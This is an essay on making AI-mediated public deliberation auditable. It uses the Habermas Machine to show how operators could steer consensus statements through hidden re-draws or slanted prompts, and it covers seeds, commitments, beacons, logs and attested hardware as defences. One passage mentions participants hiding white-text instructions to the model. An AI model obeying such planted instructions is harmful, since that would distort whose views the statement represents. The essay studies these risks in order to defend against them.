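# Publishing Prompts, Model Versions and Logs When AI Assists Public Deliberation

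## What an AI mediator does and what there is to disclose

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, usually chosen by lot, who discuss a public question and write recommendations on it. In a public consultation, a ministry or town council invites anyone who wishes to send in their views. In both, someone has to condense many separate remarks into a few paragraphs that the group can endorse or a government can act on. Some organisers now give part of that work to a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue a text one word or part of a word at a time. An AI mediator is a language-model system that summarises participants' views or drafts statements for them to endorse. The operator is the body that configures and runs it.

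Whoever drafts such a text has power over its framing, meaning which aspects of the issue it emphasizes and how it describes them. Human note-takers and facilitators have always had this power. An AI mediator concentrates it, because one sentence of instructions that no participant sees can bias the drafts at every table at once, and because the model may have biases that the operator neither chose nor noticed. A common remedy is disclosure, in which the operator publishes the instructions, names the exact model and its settings, and releases a record of the drafts. How much this achieves depends on where in the process the framing happens, as the example of a single system shows.

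### How the Habermas Machine produces a statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is a convenient example because its makers described it in detail and ran experiments with 5,734 adults living in the UK. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) call it a "caucus mediator", after human mediators who meet each party privately before proposing something all of them might accept. The machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

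The process starts with a question. The developers wrote 175 questions and asked Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter language model underneath the system, for 10,000 more in the same style. They vetted the results on criteria including safety and clarity, which left about 5,500. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that this lets the AI system set the political agenda, with the designers removing whatever might cause offence. That slightly overstates the case, since people wrote the seed questions and approved the final list. But whoever runs such a system, the choice of question limits the discussion. "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" calls for a yes or no, and a group that would rather discuss civic education has to work it into their answers.

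Participants then work in groups of about five. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words in private; the average was 65. These opinions are the mediator's only input at this stage.

A generative model then reads the question and the opinions and writes sixteen candidate statements, or drafts, most of which the group never sees. The model is a version of Chinchilla trained further on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly. All sixteen candidates come from the same model and the same input, so they differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. A second paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), says that the set should ideally mirror the spread of majority and minority opinion, while single drafts try out different framings. It acknowledges that the 2024 system had no special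 mechanism to make the candidates diverse or representative. The system only prevented the model from proposing exactly the same statement more than once, so sixteen rewordings of one compromise would have been allowed.

The model has the most room to frame the issue at this step, and it can add things that nobody said. An explainer on the discussion forum LessWrong, *habermas machine*, works through a session from the paper's supplementary materials on whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement leaned against compulsion and proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout. No participant had suggested this. The proposal may well have been good, but it came from the model and went back to the group as part of a statement of the group's own view.

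A second and much smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, then estimates how each member would vote. Its makers call it a personalised reward model. It reads the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and returns a number *r* for how much that person is likely to agree. The makers trained it on real rankings by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, in which the probability that someone prefers candidate *i* to candidate *j* is

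e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)).

Sorting the candidates by *r* gives a predicted ranking for each person. No one in the group sees these predictions. If they are less accurate for some people than for others, the process favours the people whose rankings the model predicts well. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say those likely to lose out are people who write in non-standard English, struggle to put their views into words, or differ from those who supplied the training data.

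The system then combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election under the Schulze method. For every pair of candidates, it counts how many members would rank one above the other. The results can form a circle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X, so the method also looks at chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its weakest win, and X finishes ahead of Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain back. The makers wanted a rule that keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. If three members of a group of five favour a view that appears in three slightly different wordings, and each prefers a different wording, a simple count of first choices would elect a rival statement with two supporters. Under the Schulze method, each wording beats the rival by three to two. Duplicates therefore don't hurt the view they express, but they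 take places that other statements could have filled, and any voting rule can choose only among the statements the model wrote.

This step is the easiest to inspect, because an operator can write the rule down in a paragraph. Choosing the rule is a political decision, even when an engineer makes it. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues called the rule a "transparent lever" and pointed out that a different one could deliberately amplify minority voices. An earlier version of the system was tested with several rules, from one that weighted everyone equally to one that considered only the most dissenting member.

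The system repeats the whole exercise to produce several winners, usually four according to *habermas machine*, and the real participants rate and rank them. If sixteen drafts compete for each of the four places, the system writes 64 drafts to produce the four that people see. It combines the participants' rankings under the same Schulze rule to select one statement, and each person writes a private critique of it. The generative model uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write revised versions. The participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the winning revision. A round takes about fifteen minutes. The operator decides in advance how many statements people see and how many chances they get to object, which was one in these experiments. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements.

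### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to act as mediator. These mediators were not professionals, but they were trained in the task and could earn a bonus for every statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The experiment had no critique step, so it compared only first attempts. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words against 105, and length by itself raised people's ratings, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's perspective. The panel's ratings showed no statistical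 difference between machine and human statements in how fairly they summarized the discussion or whether they included the minority view.

The result on minorities comes from a different method. The researchers converted every opinion and statement into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, drew a line between "yes, I agree" and "no, I disagree" for each question, and located each text along that line. They then calculated what mix of majority and minority opinions would match the group statement's position. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, equal to their share of the group, and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. The researchers interpret this as the first statement appealing to the majority, the minority objecting, and the revision moving towards the objectors.

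That is decent evidence that the machine doesn't flatten dissent. It is much weaker evidence about framing, because the line runs only from yes to no. Two statements could oppose compulsory voting, one on grounds of liberty and the other in favour of turnout campaigns, and sit at the same point on the line while leading the discussion in quite different directions.

Framing matters more because the statements changed people's views. Across the three main sets of groups, the gap between the two sides' shares widened by about eight percentage points on average, as members converged on one position. In one set, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups who only read one another's opinions, without a mediator, did not converge. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, whom the Sortition Foundation had recruited to match the UK population, support for reducing the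 number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no significant relationship between slant in the statements and such shifts. They also saw similar convergence in rounds where participants preferred a human mediator's statement to the AI's, so the effect may come from mediation in general, but whoever drafts the statement still has influence over the group.

### Winning by changing what is on the table

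The political scientist William Riker coined the word heresthetic, from a Greek root meaning to choose. Whereas rhetoric tries to change what people want, heresthetic changes the options in front of them or the dimension along which they compare those options. A *Comment* on Riker's work quotes him on "the manipulation of the structure of tastes and alternatives". Riker (1986), in *The art of political manipulation*, told twelve stories of it, including Lincoln outmanoeuvring Douglas in their debates and a parliamentary trick that defeated the Equal Rights Amendment in the Virginia Senate in 1980. *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (Policy & Politics, 2018) describes the form most relevant to an AI mediator, in which politicians reframe an unpopular policy to draw on latent attitudes favourable to it. Similarly, a group that has split over fining non-voters may unite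 behind spending money on turnout. Even if every member votes freely and sincerely, the result still depends on who thought of adding turnout to the list. The people in Riker's stories did this on purpose, but a language model can have the same effect without anyone intending it. An operator who does intend it can add a line of instructions or generate more drafts until a convenient one turns up.

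### What an operator can publish

Proposals for disclosure usually cover some or all of four things, two of which are the system prompt and the model snapshot. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives before it sees any participant's text, such as "write a neutral summary and mention points of disagreement". A model snapshot is a fixed set of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A product name doesn't identify a snapshot, because a company can change the weights and keep the name.

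Sampling settings control how the model picks each next fragment of text. The model gives every possible fragment a score *z* and turns the scores into probabilities. The temperature *T* makes those probabilities proportional to e^(z/T), so a higher temperature spreads the model's choices more widely beyond the likeliest fragments. Another setting, the random seed, fixes the starting point of the sequence of random draws. In the Habermas Machine, the sixteen drafts differ only by chance, so the temperature also affects how much variety the simulated voters have to choose from.

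The deliberation log records the session's inputs and prompts, every draft the model generated, the selections among those drafts, any manual edits, and the votes. It is by far the largest of the four, and the most sensitive because the inputs are people's political opinions.

The choices that shape a statement are spread unevenly across these records. For the Habermas Machine the picture looks roughly like this:

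| Choice | Who or what makes it | Where a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | Operator, here with a model drafting | None of the four, unless the log starts before the session |
| What counts as a good statement | Earlier participants' ratings, through training | Model snapshot and training data; the prompt holds only part |
| Which sixteen drafts exist | Generative model and chance | Deliberation log, if it keeps the losing drafts |
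| How each member would rank them | Reward model | Deliberation log, if it keeps the predictions |
| How to combine the rankings | Operator | The program code or a plain description of the rule |
| How many statements people see, and how often they can object | Operator | Deliberation log |

The system prompt, the item people most often request, matters little here. Most of the steering came from training and isn't written down anywhere. The makers did release their questions and the human feedback data, which helps. Tessler and colleagues note in 2026 that one could also build such a system from ordinary chatbots with suitable instructions, in which case the prompt would have much more influence and be far more worth reading. But that version may work less well. *habermas machine* reports that when a much larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was asked to predict people's rankings without any special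 training, it beat chance but always did significantly worse than the small trained model. An operator may therefore have to choose between a mediator that predicts people's rankings well and one whose instructions a lay person can read.

### Four reasons to publish

People who call for disclosure tend to mean several things by it, and these need different records.

One use of disclosure is to spot a slanted instruction. If the system prompt tells the model to stress the cost of a policy, or to leave out calls for abolition, anyone who reads the prompt will notice, without technical equipment. This is the easiest use of disclosure, but it catches only slant that someone wrote into a prompt the operator really used.

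A reviewer can also re-run the process by feeding the published inputs and prompt to the same model and checking whether the results resemble the statement the group received. The reviewer needs the model snapshot and sampling settings as well as the prompt, and needs them for two models in a system like the Habermas Machine. Publishing only the prompt and a product name is not enough if the model's weights have changed since the session.

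The log is the most important record for tracing a phrase to its source. A reader who sees "the government should invest in turnout" in the final text may want to know which participant, if any, said so. For the compulsory-voting session, the LessWrong explainer could show that no participant had made this proposal because the makers had published the session's opinions next to its statements. The log could not show why the model came up with the proposal, which takes methods for tracing influence inside the system.

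The last purpose, deterring misuse, influences the operator before the session starts. An operator who knows that every draft will be published has less freedom to practise the hidden re-draw, generating new drafts off the record until a preferred one appears. Deterrence can work with few readers, but it requires a real chance that one competent person will look at the record and some reason to believe that the record is complete. The second condition is hard to meet because the operator keeps the record.

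### Participants and outside reviewers

A participant in one of these sessions has about fifteen minutes per question and sees a handful of finished statements. She can use a short explanation in plain words, early enough to act on, that covers five things: that a model wrote the statements, what instructions it had, how the system interpreted her opinion, which options it left out, and how to object. The prompt, the seed and a file of 64 drafts would be of little use to her at that point. Tessler and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that the system could show people its predictions of their preferences during the deliberation, so that they can correct the wrong ones. Participants are best placed to do this because they know what they meant. If the reward model has taken a sarcastic sentence literally, the person who wrote it will notice immediately, while a stranger reading the log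 may not.

The same paper describes a method for large groups as a proposal that still needs testing. A thousand residents would sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then look for common ground among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. A participant could compare her table's statement with the one a level up and see what had been left out, without reading a thousand opinions.

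Outside reviewers check the process without having taken part in it or run it. They may be journalists, academics, election monitors or campaign groups that dislike the outcome. They have weeks to work, and perhaps a budget for running models. They can compare hundreds of groups and find patterns that no single table would notice, such as drafts mentioning cost three times as often as the participants did. But they cannot know what anyone meant, and they depend on what the operator hands over, so they need complete, machine-readable files, access to the model itself, and some way to check that nothing is missing. A one-page explanation that serves participants well gives reviewers almost nothing to test.

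## What a published record can prove in principle

An outside reviewer who holds a prompt, a model name and a finished statement wants to know whether the first two produced the third. That is hard to settle because the model picks its words partly at random, so the statement a group receives is one draw from a probability distribution over every text it could write:

statement ~ P(text | s, m, t, x)

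Here *s* is the system prompt, *m* the model snapshot, *t* the sampling settings and *x* the participants' inputs, in the exact order and layout the model received. Changing any of the four changes the distribution.

Even a reviewer who knows the whole setup can rarely declare a statement impossible, because almost any fluent text has some small chance of appearing. The reviewer can only calculate how unlikely it was. In an honest run, the operator fixes the four items before seeing any results and accepts the first draw. For the Habermas Machine, that means accepting the first sixteen drafts and the one the voting rule picks. An operator can cheat by altering one of the four items, choosing among several draws, or editing the text afterwards.

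A fifth item, the random seed, removes most of the randomness from a model's output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) studies how a customer can check that a company ran the model it advertises. It specifies a run by the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed. When the company and the checker shared a seed, more than 98% of the tokens, or word fragments, matched. The rest differed because of rounding, which varies with the hardware. *EigenAI* (2026), a company paper, reports exact matches on one type of graphics chip and tiny numerical deviations between types.

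The table assumes that the reviewer can run the model.

| Published item | Abuse it exposes | Abuse it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction that openly favours one side | A different prompt in the real run; slant from training; re-draws |
| Model snapshot | A switch to another model, or an update under the same product name | Slant already in that snapshot; re-draws |
| Sampling settings | A temperature so low that rarer framings almost never appear | A choice among many draws at those settings |
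| Random seed | A statement that someone wrote or edited by hand | A search through many seeds for a convenient one |
| Participants' inputs | A dropped or reworded opinion, if its author checks | Invented participants; a convenient ordering |
| All drafts, selections and votes | A selection that broke the announced rule | Drafts that nobody recorded |

Without the seed, a reviewer can test whether a batch of statements looks like the model's usual output, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that many different texts would pass. Some other checks compare compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. An operator could get a perfect score on these by writing a statement by hand, feeding it through the model and recording the internal values. A match therefore doesn't show that the model wrote the statement, because the model can process any text.

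### The hidden re-draw

Suppose an operator would like a statement on compulsory voting to treat it mainly as a question of cost, and that the published setup, run honestly, gives this framing in 5% of drafts. If the operator re-draws in secret, the chance of having seen the favoured framing at least once after *g* tries is

1 − 0.95^g

With 14 tries that comes to about 51%, and with 45 tries about 90%. A draft takes seconds, so 45 tries are less work than writing one biased paragraph. The published record is still truthful, because the operator did use that prompt, model and settings, and the model did write that statement. Adding the seed doesn't help, because the operator publishes the seed of the attempt they chose. A reviewer who re-runs that attempt gets the same text and is more confident than before.

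The same calculation applies when a company picks which of its own files auditors may inspect. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 files, ten of them bad, from which 100 are sampled at random. One honest draw misses all ten bad files with probability 0.35. If the company can secretly draw five times and show the best result, that probability rises to 0.88.

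One table's statement proves nothing here, because an honest draw produces the cost framing 5% of the time. Results from many tables can be stronger evidence. If 20 tables each get one honest draw, on average one will have the cost framing, and the chance of five or more is about 0.3%. An operator who tried 14 times at every table to get that framing would end up with it at about ten, and a reviewer who investigates at five or more would almost certainly notice. With three tries per table, the rate rises from 5% to about 14%, and the reviewer would investigate about one time in seven. An operator who cares about a single table runs little risk of being caught.

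The reviewer also has to find out that the honest rate is 5%, which means re-running the setup and counting. The margin of error on a rate *p* after *n* re-runs is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

so 400 re-runs pin down a 5% rate to within about two percentage points. That uncertainty matters: if the true rate were 7%, the chance of five or more tables would be about 1%, roughly four times as high. Each table also submits different opinions, so the rate may vary between tables, and estimating it separately for 20 of them takes 8,000 re-runs.

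Reviewers can fool themselves in the same way that operators can fool them. Somebody who dislikes the outcome might check a hundred framings and report the one that looks suspicious. If the framings vary independently, there is a 23% chance that at least one crosses the 0.3% line even when the process is honest. A reviewer should therefore name the framing before reading the statements, or apply a much stricter threshold.

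Even strong statistical evidence may come too late to change a result. In *Mochary v. Caputo* (1985), a case before the Supreme Court of New Jersey, Republicans challenged the way a county clerk drew capsules from a box to decide which party took the first line on the ballot. The Democrats had come first in 40 of 41 draws. The court put the odds at less than one in 50 billion and wrote that "few persons of reason will accept the explanation of blind chance". But nobody had shown fraud, the election was over, and the draw stood. The judges listed ways to make future draws easier to observe, such as using larger capsules, removing any barrier between clerk and witnesses, and having the clerk face the room. They advised the parties to settle such procedures beforehand, because courts can do little afterwards.

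People can't watch a computer make a random draw, so physical fixes such as larger capsules don't help. Cryptographers have developed substitutes, each of which solves part of this problem.

### Sealing the setup before submissions open

A commitment fixes the contents of a file without revealing them, and anyone may keep a copy of it. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same fingerprint.

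The operator writes a single file containing the system prompt, the fingerprint of the model's weights, the settings, the number of drafts and the selection rule. It adds a long random string so nobody can work out the contents by hashing likely prompts. Before submissions open, it publishes the file's fingerprint somewhere with a reliable date. After the session, it releases the file and the random string, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

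This stops an operator from reading the submissions, seeing that most of them raise concerns about cost, and then adding a line that plays cost down. If the prompt doesn't need to stay secret, publishing it in full on the same day works better, because people can object in time. The envelope is for cases where participants might tailor their submissions to the AI if they saw the prompt. For the same reason, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way for funding agencies to keep their scoring instructions from applicants and still prove that they used them.

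A commitment by itself doesn't stop an operator from registering 45 versions and later revealing the one that turned out best. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which concerns proofs that a model ran correctly, notes that a binding commitment doesn't prevent a search over candidates before anyone accepts one of them. The paper's library leaves it to outside services to enforce a single registration.

Karamuk and colleagues describe a service in which several independent servers each accept only one commitment under a given name, and a reviewer requires a receipt from all of them. As long as at least one server is honest, two commitments under the same name cannot both get receipts from every server. This rule suits public deliberation rather well because everyone can agree in advance on an obvious name, such as "table 7, first round". The protection disappears if the reviewer accepts whatever name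 the operator supplies afterwards.

### A seed that nobody chose

*Seal, Then Sample* and Karamuk and colleagues both use public randomness for the next step. *Winning the Caucus Race* (2018), a paper on choosing leaders fairly in computer networks, explains that anyone who produces randomness privately can keep producing it until the result suits them. A public randomness beacon is a service that broadcasts a fresh random number on a fixed schedule. Under the specification from NIST, the US standards institute, a beacon emits a 512-bit value at regular intervals, for example once a minute. The beacon signs and dates each value and links it to earlier ones, and past values stay public.

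The recipe in NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* has three steps. The organiser publishes a statement *S* describing exactly what it will do with the random value from a named future time. When the time comes, it takes that value, *R*, and computes the seed

Z = Hash(S‖R)

where ‖ means joining the two end to end. It then does what *S* promised, using *Z* for every random choice.

With an AI mediator, the operator must also publish a fingerprint of all the inputs in their final order, after submissions close and before the beacon value appears. Otherwise it could reorder the inputs to get a new draw without changing the seed. Five opinions can go into the prompt in 120 different orders. If each order behaves like a fresh draw, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one will produce the 5% framing. Karamuk and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which a company reorders its files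 or adds a dummy one. Once the inputs are fixed too, the operator can give every draft its own seed by adding the table and draft numbers before hashing.

Publishing the random seed before the model runs guards against an operator secretly generating many drafts and choosing a favorite. The operator can still generate extra drafts in private, but nobody has to prove that none exist, because only one set of outputs matches the published seed. This works only if the same seed and inputs reliably produce the same text.

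It also requires an honest beacon. NIST suggests that *S* include a commitment to a secret value, which the organiser mixes into the seed and later reveals, so that even a corrupt beacon couldn't predict the result. Karamuk and colleagues use a network of beacon operators that issues a value every three seconds, and no group of operators smaller than a set threshold can predict it.

Accidents are harder to handle, because an operator can fake one. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) describes a party that dislikes the result and decides to "hit the reset button", claiming that a system failure lost its share of the random number. The paper says the NIST beacon format relies on reputation to prevent this. An operator whose statement came out badly could report a crash and start again under a later beacon value. Requiring any repeat to use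 the original seed removes the incentive, because the repeat would produce the same text. Karamuk and colleagues are stricter and treat an incomplete record as a failed audit, which also penalizes operators whose servers really did go down.

The model will sometimes write something garbled or offensive that no organiser would want to read out. If the rules let the operator reject unsuitable drafts, each rejection gives the operator another draw. With three rejections, the chance of getting a framing that appears in 5% of drafts rises to about 19%. Someone other than the operator could decide which drafts to reject, or the operator could publish every rejected draft with a reason.

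### A log that nobody can rewrite, and what it omits

Whoever holds an ordinary log file can edit it. In an append-only log, every new entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, so altering or deleting an early entry would change every fingerprint from that point on. If the operator shows participants the latest fingerprint at the end of a session, each of them can later use it to check whether anything recorded up to then has changed. Bicakci recommends this kind of log for grant decisions. A dishonest operator might show one log to participants and another to reviewers, and the two groups would have to compare fingerprints to find out.

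A log protects only the drafts entered in it. A log of 64 drafts in perfect order looks the same whether the model wrote 64 drafts that evening or 6,400, and cryptography applied to the entries cannot reveal drafts that were never logged. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own protocol, where sampling from a fixed set shows the quality of that set but someone else has to establish that nothing was left out. They add that auditing standards state this limit openly and that election auditors use a separate check for completeness.

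Evidence that the log is complete therefore has to come from outside it. Participants can supply some of this evidence for the inputs. If everyone gets a receipt and a fair number of people look up their own opinion, an operator who drops opinions will probably get caught. For drafts, the best outside evidence may be the billing records of the company that hosts the model, which would show how many requests the operator's account made. But those records would miss drafts made through a second account or with a model downloaded to a laptop. A seed from a public beacon is better where feasible, because it makes unrecorded drafts useless.

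The seed doesn't protect against false inputs. If the operator invents ten participants before submissions close, the invented opinions go into the fingerprint with the rest, and every later check succeeds.

### Letting someone else run the model

The simplest way to stop an operator from interfering with a run is to have someone else carry it out. A university or an electoral commission could take the sealed prompt and the closed inputs, run the model once and publish the result. This needs little cryptography, and the public can understand it. But it requires trusting the third party not to collude with the operator, and giving it a large collection of people's political opinions.

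Some processors can act as the third party. A trusted execution environment is an area of a chip that the rest of the machine, including its owner, cannot read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip computes a fingerprint of everything loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signature also covers a fresh number from the reviewer, so nobody can reuse an old signature. The reviewer compares the fingerprint with an approved one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for safety tests. Its signed report includes hashes of the weights and code, and the system binds the outputs to an approved version of the audit.

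Bicakci's proposal is the closest to a public consultation. When the agency adopts the policy, it signs a list of approved fingerprints for the model, prompt template and scoring rubric, and places the list in a public log. For each application, the chip then signs a record containing the output and the fingerprints of the original submission and the cleaned version the model read. Cleaning matters because applicants can hide instructions to the model in white text, as could participants in a consultation. The agency records what it found and removed, so an auditor can check whether cleaning also removed opinions.

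The paper presents a design, with no working system or measurements. It acknowledges that a signed record doesn't show that the model is unbiased or the rubric sensible, and that the record depends on the chip maker's keys. The agency would also keep the list that defines correct behaviour, which Bicakci calls a conflict of interest. Because the signed record leaves the protected area before it enters the log, an operator could run the same submission ten times, get ten valid records and log only one. Attested runs therefore need the public seed, or a rule of one run per name, just as much as runs on an ordinary computer do.

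Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the chip maker. They let whoever ran the model prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the weights or the inputs. The obstacle has been the amount of computation they require. Karvonen and colleagues cite about 2,646 seconds of work per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a statement of 126 words, perhaps 170 tokens, takes about five days, and sixteen drafts take nearly three months. *Seal, Then Sample* handles models of up to 70 billion parameters by proving only a random sample of the layers, which reduces the computation but leaves some chance of missing an error. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered full proofs too computationally demanding for routine use on models with tens of billions of parameters.

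### A slanted prompt, honestly sealed

*AI Identity* (2026) points out that protected hardware runs whatever code it receives and an audit log records whatever happens, so neither can establish that the purpose was legitimate. The same limit applies to all of these devices.

An operator who wants the cost framing and has read everything above could write thirty neutral-sounding prompts weeks before the consultation and try them on invented opinions. Suppose one of them, perhaps because it asks for "practical considerations" first, gives the cost framing in 30% of drafts. The operator seals that prompt, registers it once, waits for the beacon and runs the model on attested hardware. About six of the 20 tables get the cost framing. A reviewer re-runs the published setup 400 times, finds a rate of about 30%, and correctly concludes that six tables out of 20 is what an honest process would produce.

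The 5% in the earlier example was the rate under one particular prompt. To see anything wrong, the reviewer needs to compare it with how often the framing appears under other prompts that reasonable people would have written for the same task. Experiments would have to measure how much that rate varies. If it varies a lot, the public should debate the choice of prompt before the seal is applied.

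The same method could help a little with choosing the prompt. Groups on opposite sides of the issue could each submit a prompt by a deadline, and the beacon value could pick one, or assign the prompts at random across the tables so that a reviewer can compare the results. This would spread the power to write the instructions, but it would not reduce slant from the model's training, which would be present whichever prompt was used.

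## Re-running a published setup: measurements of reproducibility

A public seed is useful only if a re-run gives the same text, and on most commercial services it doesn't. An operator can remove one cause, the model's random choice of words, by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model take its highest-scoring token at every step. Even then, the text can change between runs.

### Why the same prompt gives different text

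Computers store the numbers inside a model to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of the arithmetic can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,230 and round the total back to 1,230, and adding another 4 would give 1,230 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,230 plus 8 would round to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that adding the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders produced 102 different totals.

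Thinking Machines Lab found that batching is the main reason a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even with random sampling turned off. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. An operator's request may be processed with three others at one moment and with forty a minute later. The other customers' text doesn't affect the operator's output, but the number of requests can change the rounding. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ. Many engineers had blamed graphics chips, which run thousands of calculations in parallel and might add up the results in whatever order they finish, but the lab found that this hardly ever happens when a language model writes text.

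The company measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The full answers comprised 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. A reviewer re-running that setup would therefore match any particular text less than 8% of the time.

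Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the low-level routines so that the additions happen in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds on ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a smaller average slowdown, about 34%, after building the routines into SGLang, a program for serving open-weight models. SGLang also accepts a separate seed for each request, so it can repeat a text exactly at temperatures above 0. An AI mediator needs that because, at temperature 0, such software would produce the same draft sixteen times instead of sixteen different drafts. A slowdown of a third is expensive for a company with millions of customers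 but hardly matters to a town council that wants 64 drafts in an evening.

Thinking Machines Lab notes that results can still differ between chips and between software versions, so an operator who wants a repeatable record has to name both.

### How much repeated runs differ

A single prompt about Feynman doesn't show how much outputs vary on other tasks. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. On some sets, a model's best and worst runs differed by as much as 15 percentage points in score.

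The wording varied much more than the answers. On questions about joke edits of band and film names, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 95% of the questions, but no question got ten identically worded replies. On college mathematics, it chose the same option every time for only half the questions, and again no question got identical wording throughout. Longer replies varied more. When the researchers ran the smallest of the five models, Llama-3-8B, on their own chips without the usual speed-ups, it gave the same results every time, which fits the later explanation about batches.

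Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Later studies, including *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), still rely on multiple-choice tests. That paper's reason is that one-letter answers are trivial to compare. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) tested something closer to free writing, with GPT-5 producing test cases for 43 software requirements. Across three runs, the overall success rate stayed near 96%, and 33 requirements had the same number of valid test cases each time, although the cases themselves could differ. Three runs of one task is thin evidence, but the pattern is similar to GPT-4o's, with totals holding fairly steady while the text changes.

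A consensus statement has no answer letter to compare, as a multiple-choice response does, and a change in wording may also change the framing. The reviewer first has to decide what counts as the same result. A person can check whether each of 400 drafts mentions the cost of enforcement, but reviewers will disagree about whether two drafts say roughly the same thing.

### Settings that closed models no longer accept

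Closed models run only on the servers of their makers and licensed partners. An operator sends text through an API, which lets one program make requests of another, and gets text back. Until recently, the operator could also set the temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists that setting as deprecated, along with two others that restrict the choice of tokens. Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if a customer changes any of the three from its default. GPT-5 doesn't let customers set a temperature either, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts requests with a custom temperature, but the value has no effect, according to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

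An ignored setting is worse for disclosure than a rejected one. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that a temperature of 0.5 sent to Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers, has no effect and produces no error. An operator could therefore publish "temperature 0.5" in good faith, and a reviewer could waste time studying the effect of a setting that was never applied.

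Fixing the seed does not guarantee identical output. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* offers "(mostly) deterministic" output to customers who fix the seed and keep everything else the same. OpenAI also returns a system fingerprint with each reply, a code that identifies the current configuration of its servers and may change a few times a year. Replies can occasionally differ even when the seed and fingerprint match, and Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns customers that this is "not uncommon". OpenAI may also be removing the seed. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that the Responses interface had no seed and that the Chat Completions interface marked it as deprecated. For Gemini models, Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* offers a "best effort" but no guarantee.

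An operator who can't set the temperature can't use it to suppress rarer framings. But the reviewer doesn't know what value the provider uses, or whether it has changed since the session.

Customers now control how much the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes five levels of effort for Claude Opus 5, from low to max, and says that Anthropic recalibrated them after Opus 4.7, so "high" doesn't mean the same amount of work on both models. A useful record for a closed model in late 2026 would give the exact model identifier, the effort level and the system fingerprint where there is one.

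### How long a snapshot lasts

A reviewer also needs the model to still be available. Anthropic publishes its retirement dates, and *Clarification needed*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, reproduces part of OpenAI's list. The lifetimes below run from the date in each snapshot's name to its shutdown.

| Snapshot | Date in its name | Shutdown | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
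| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |

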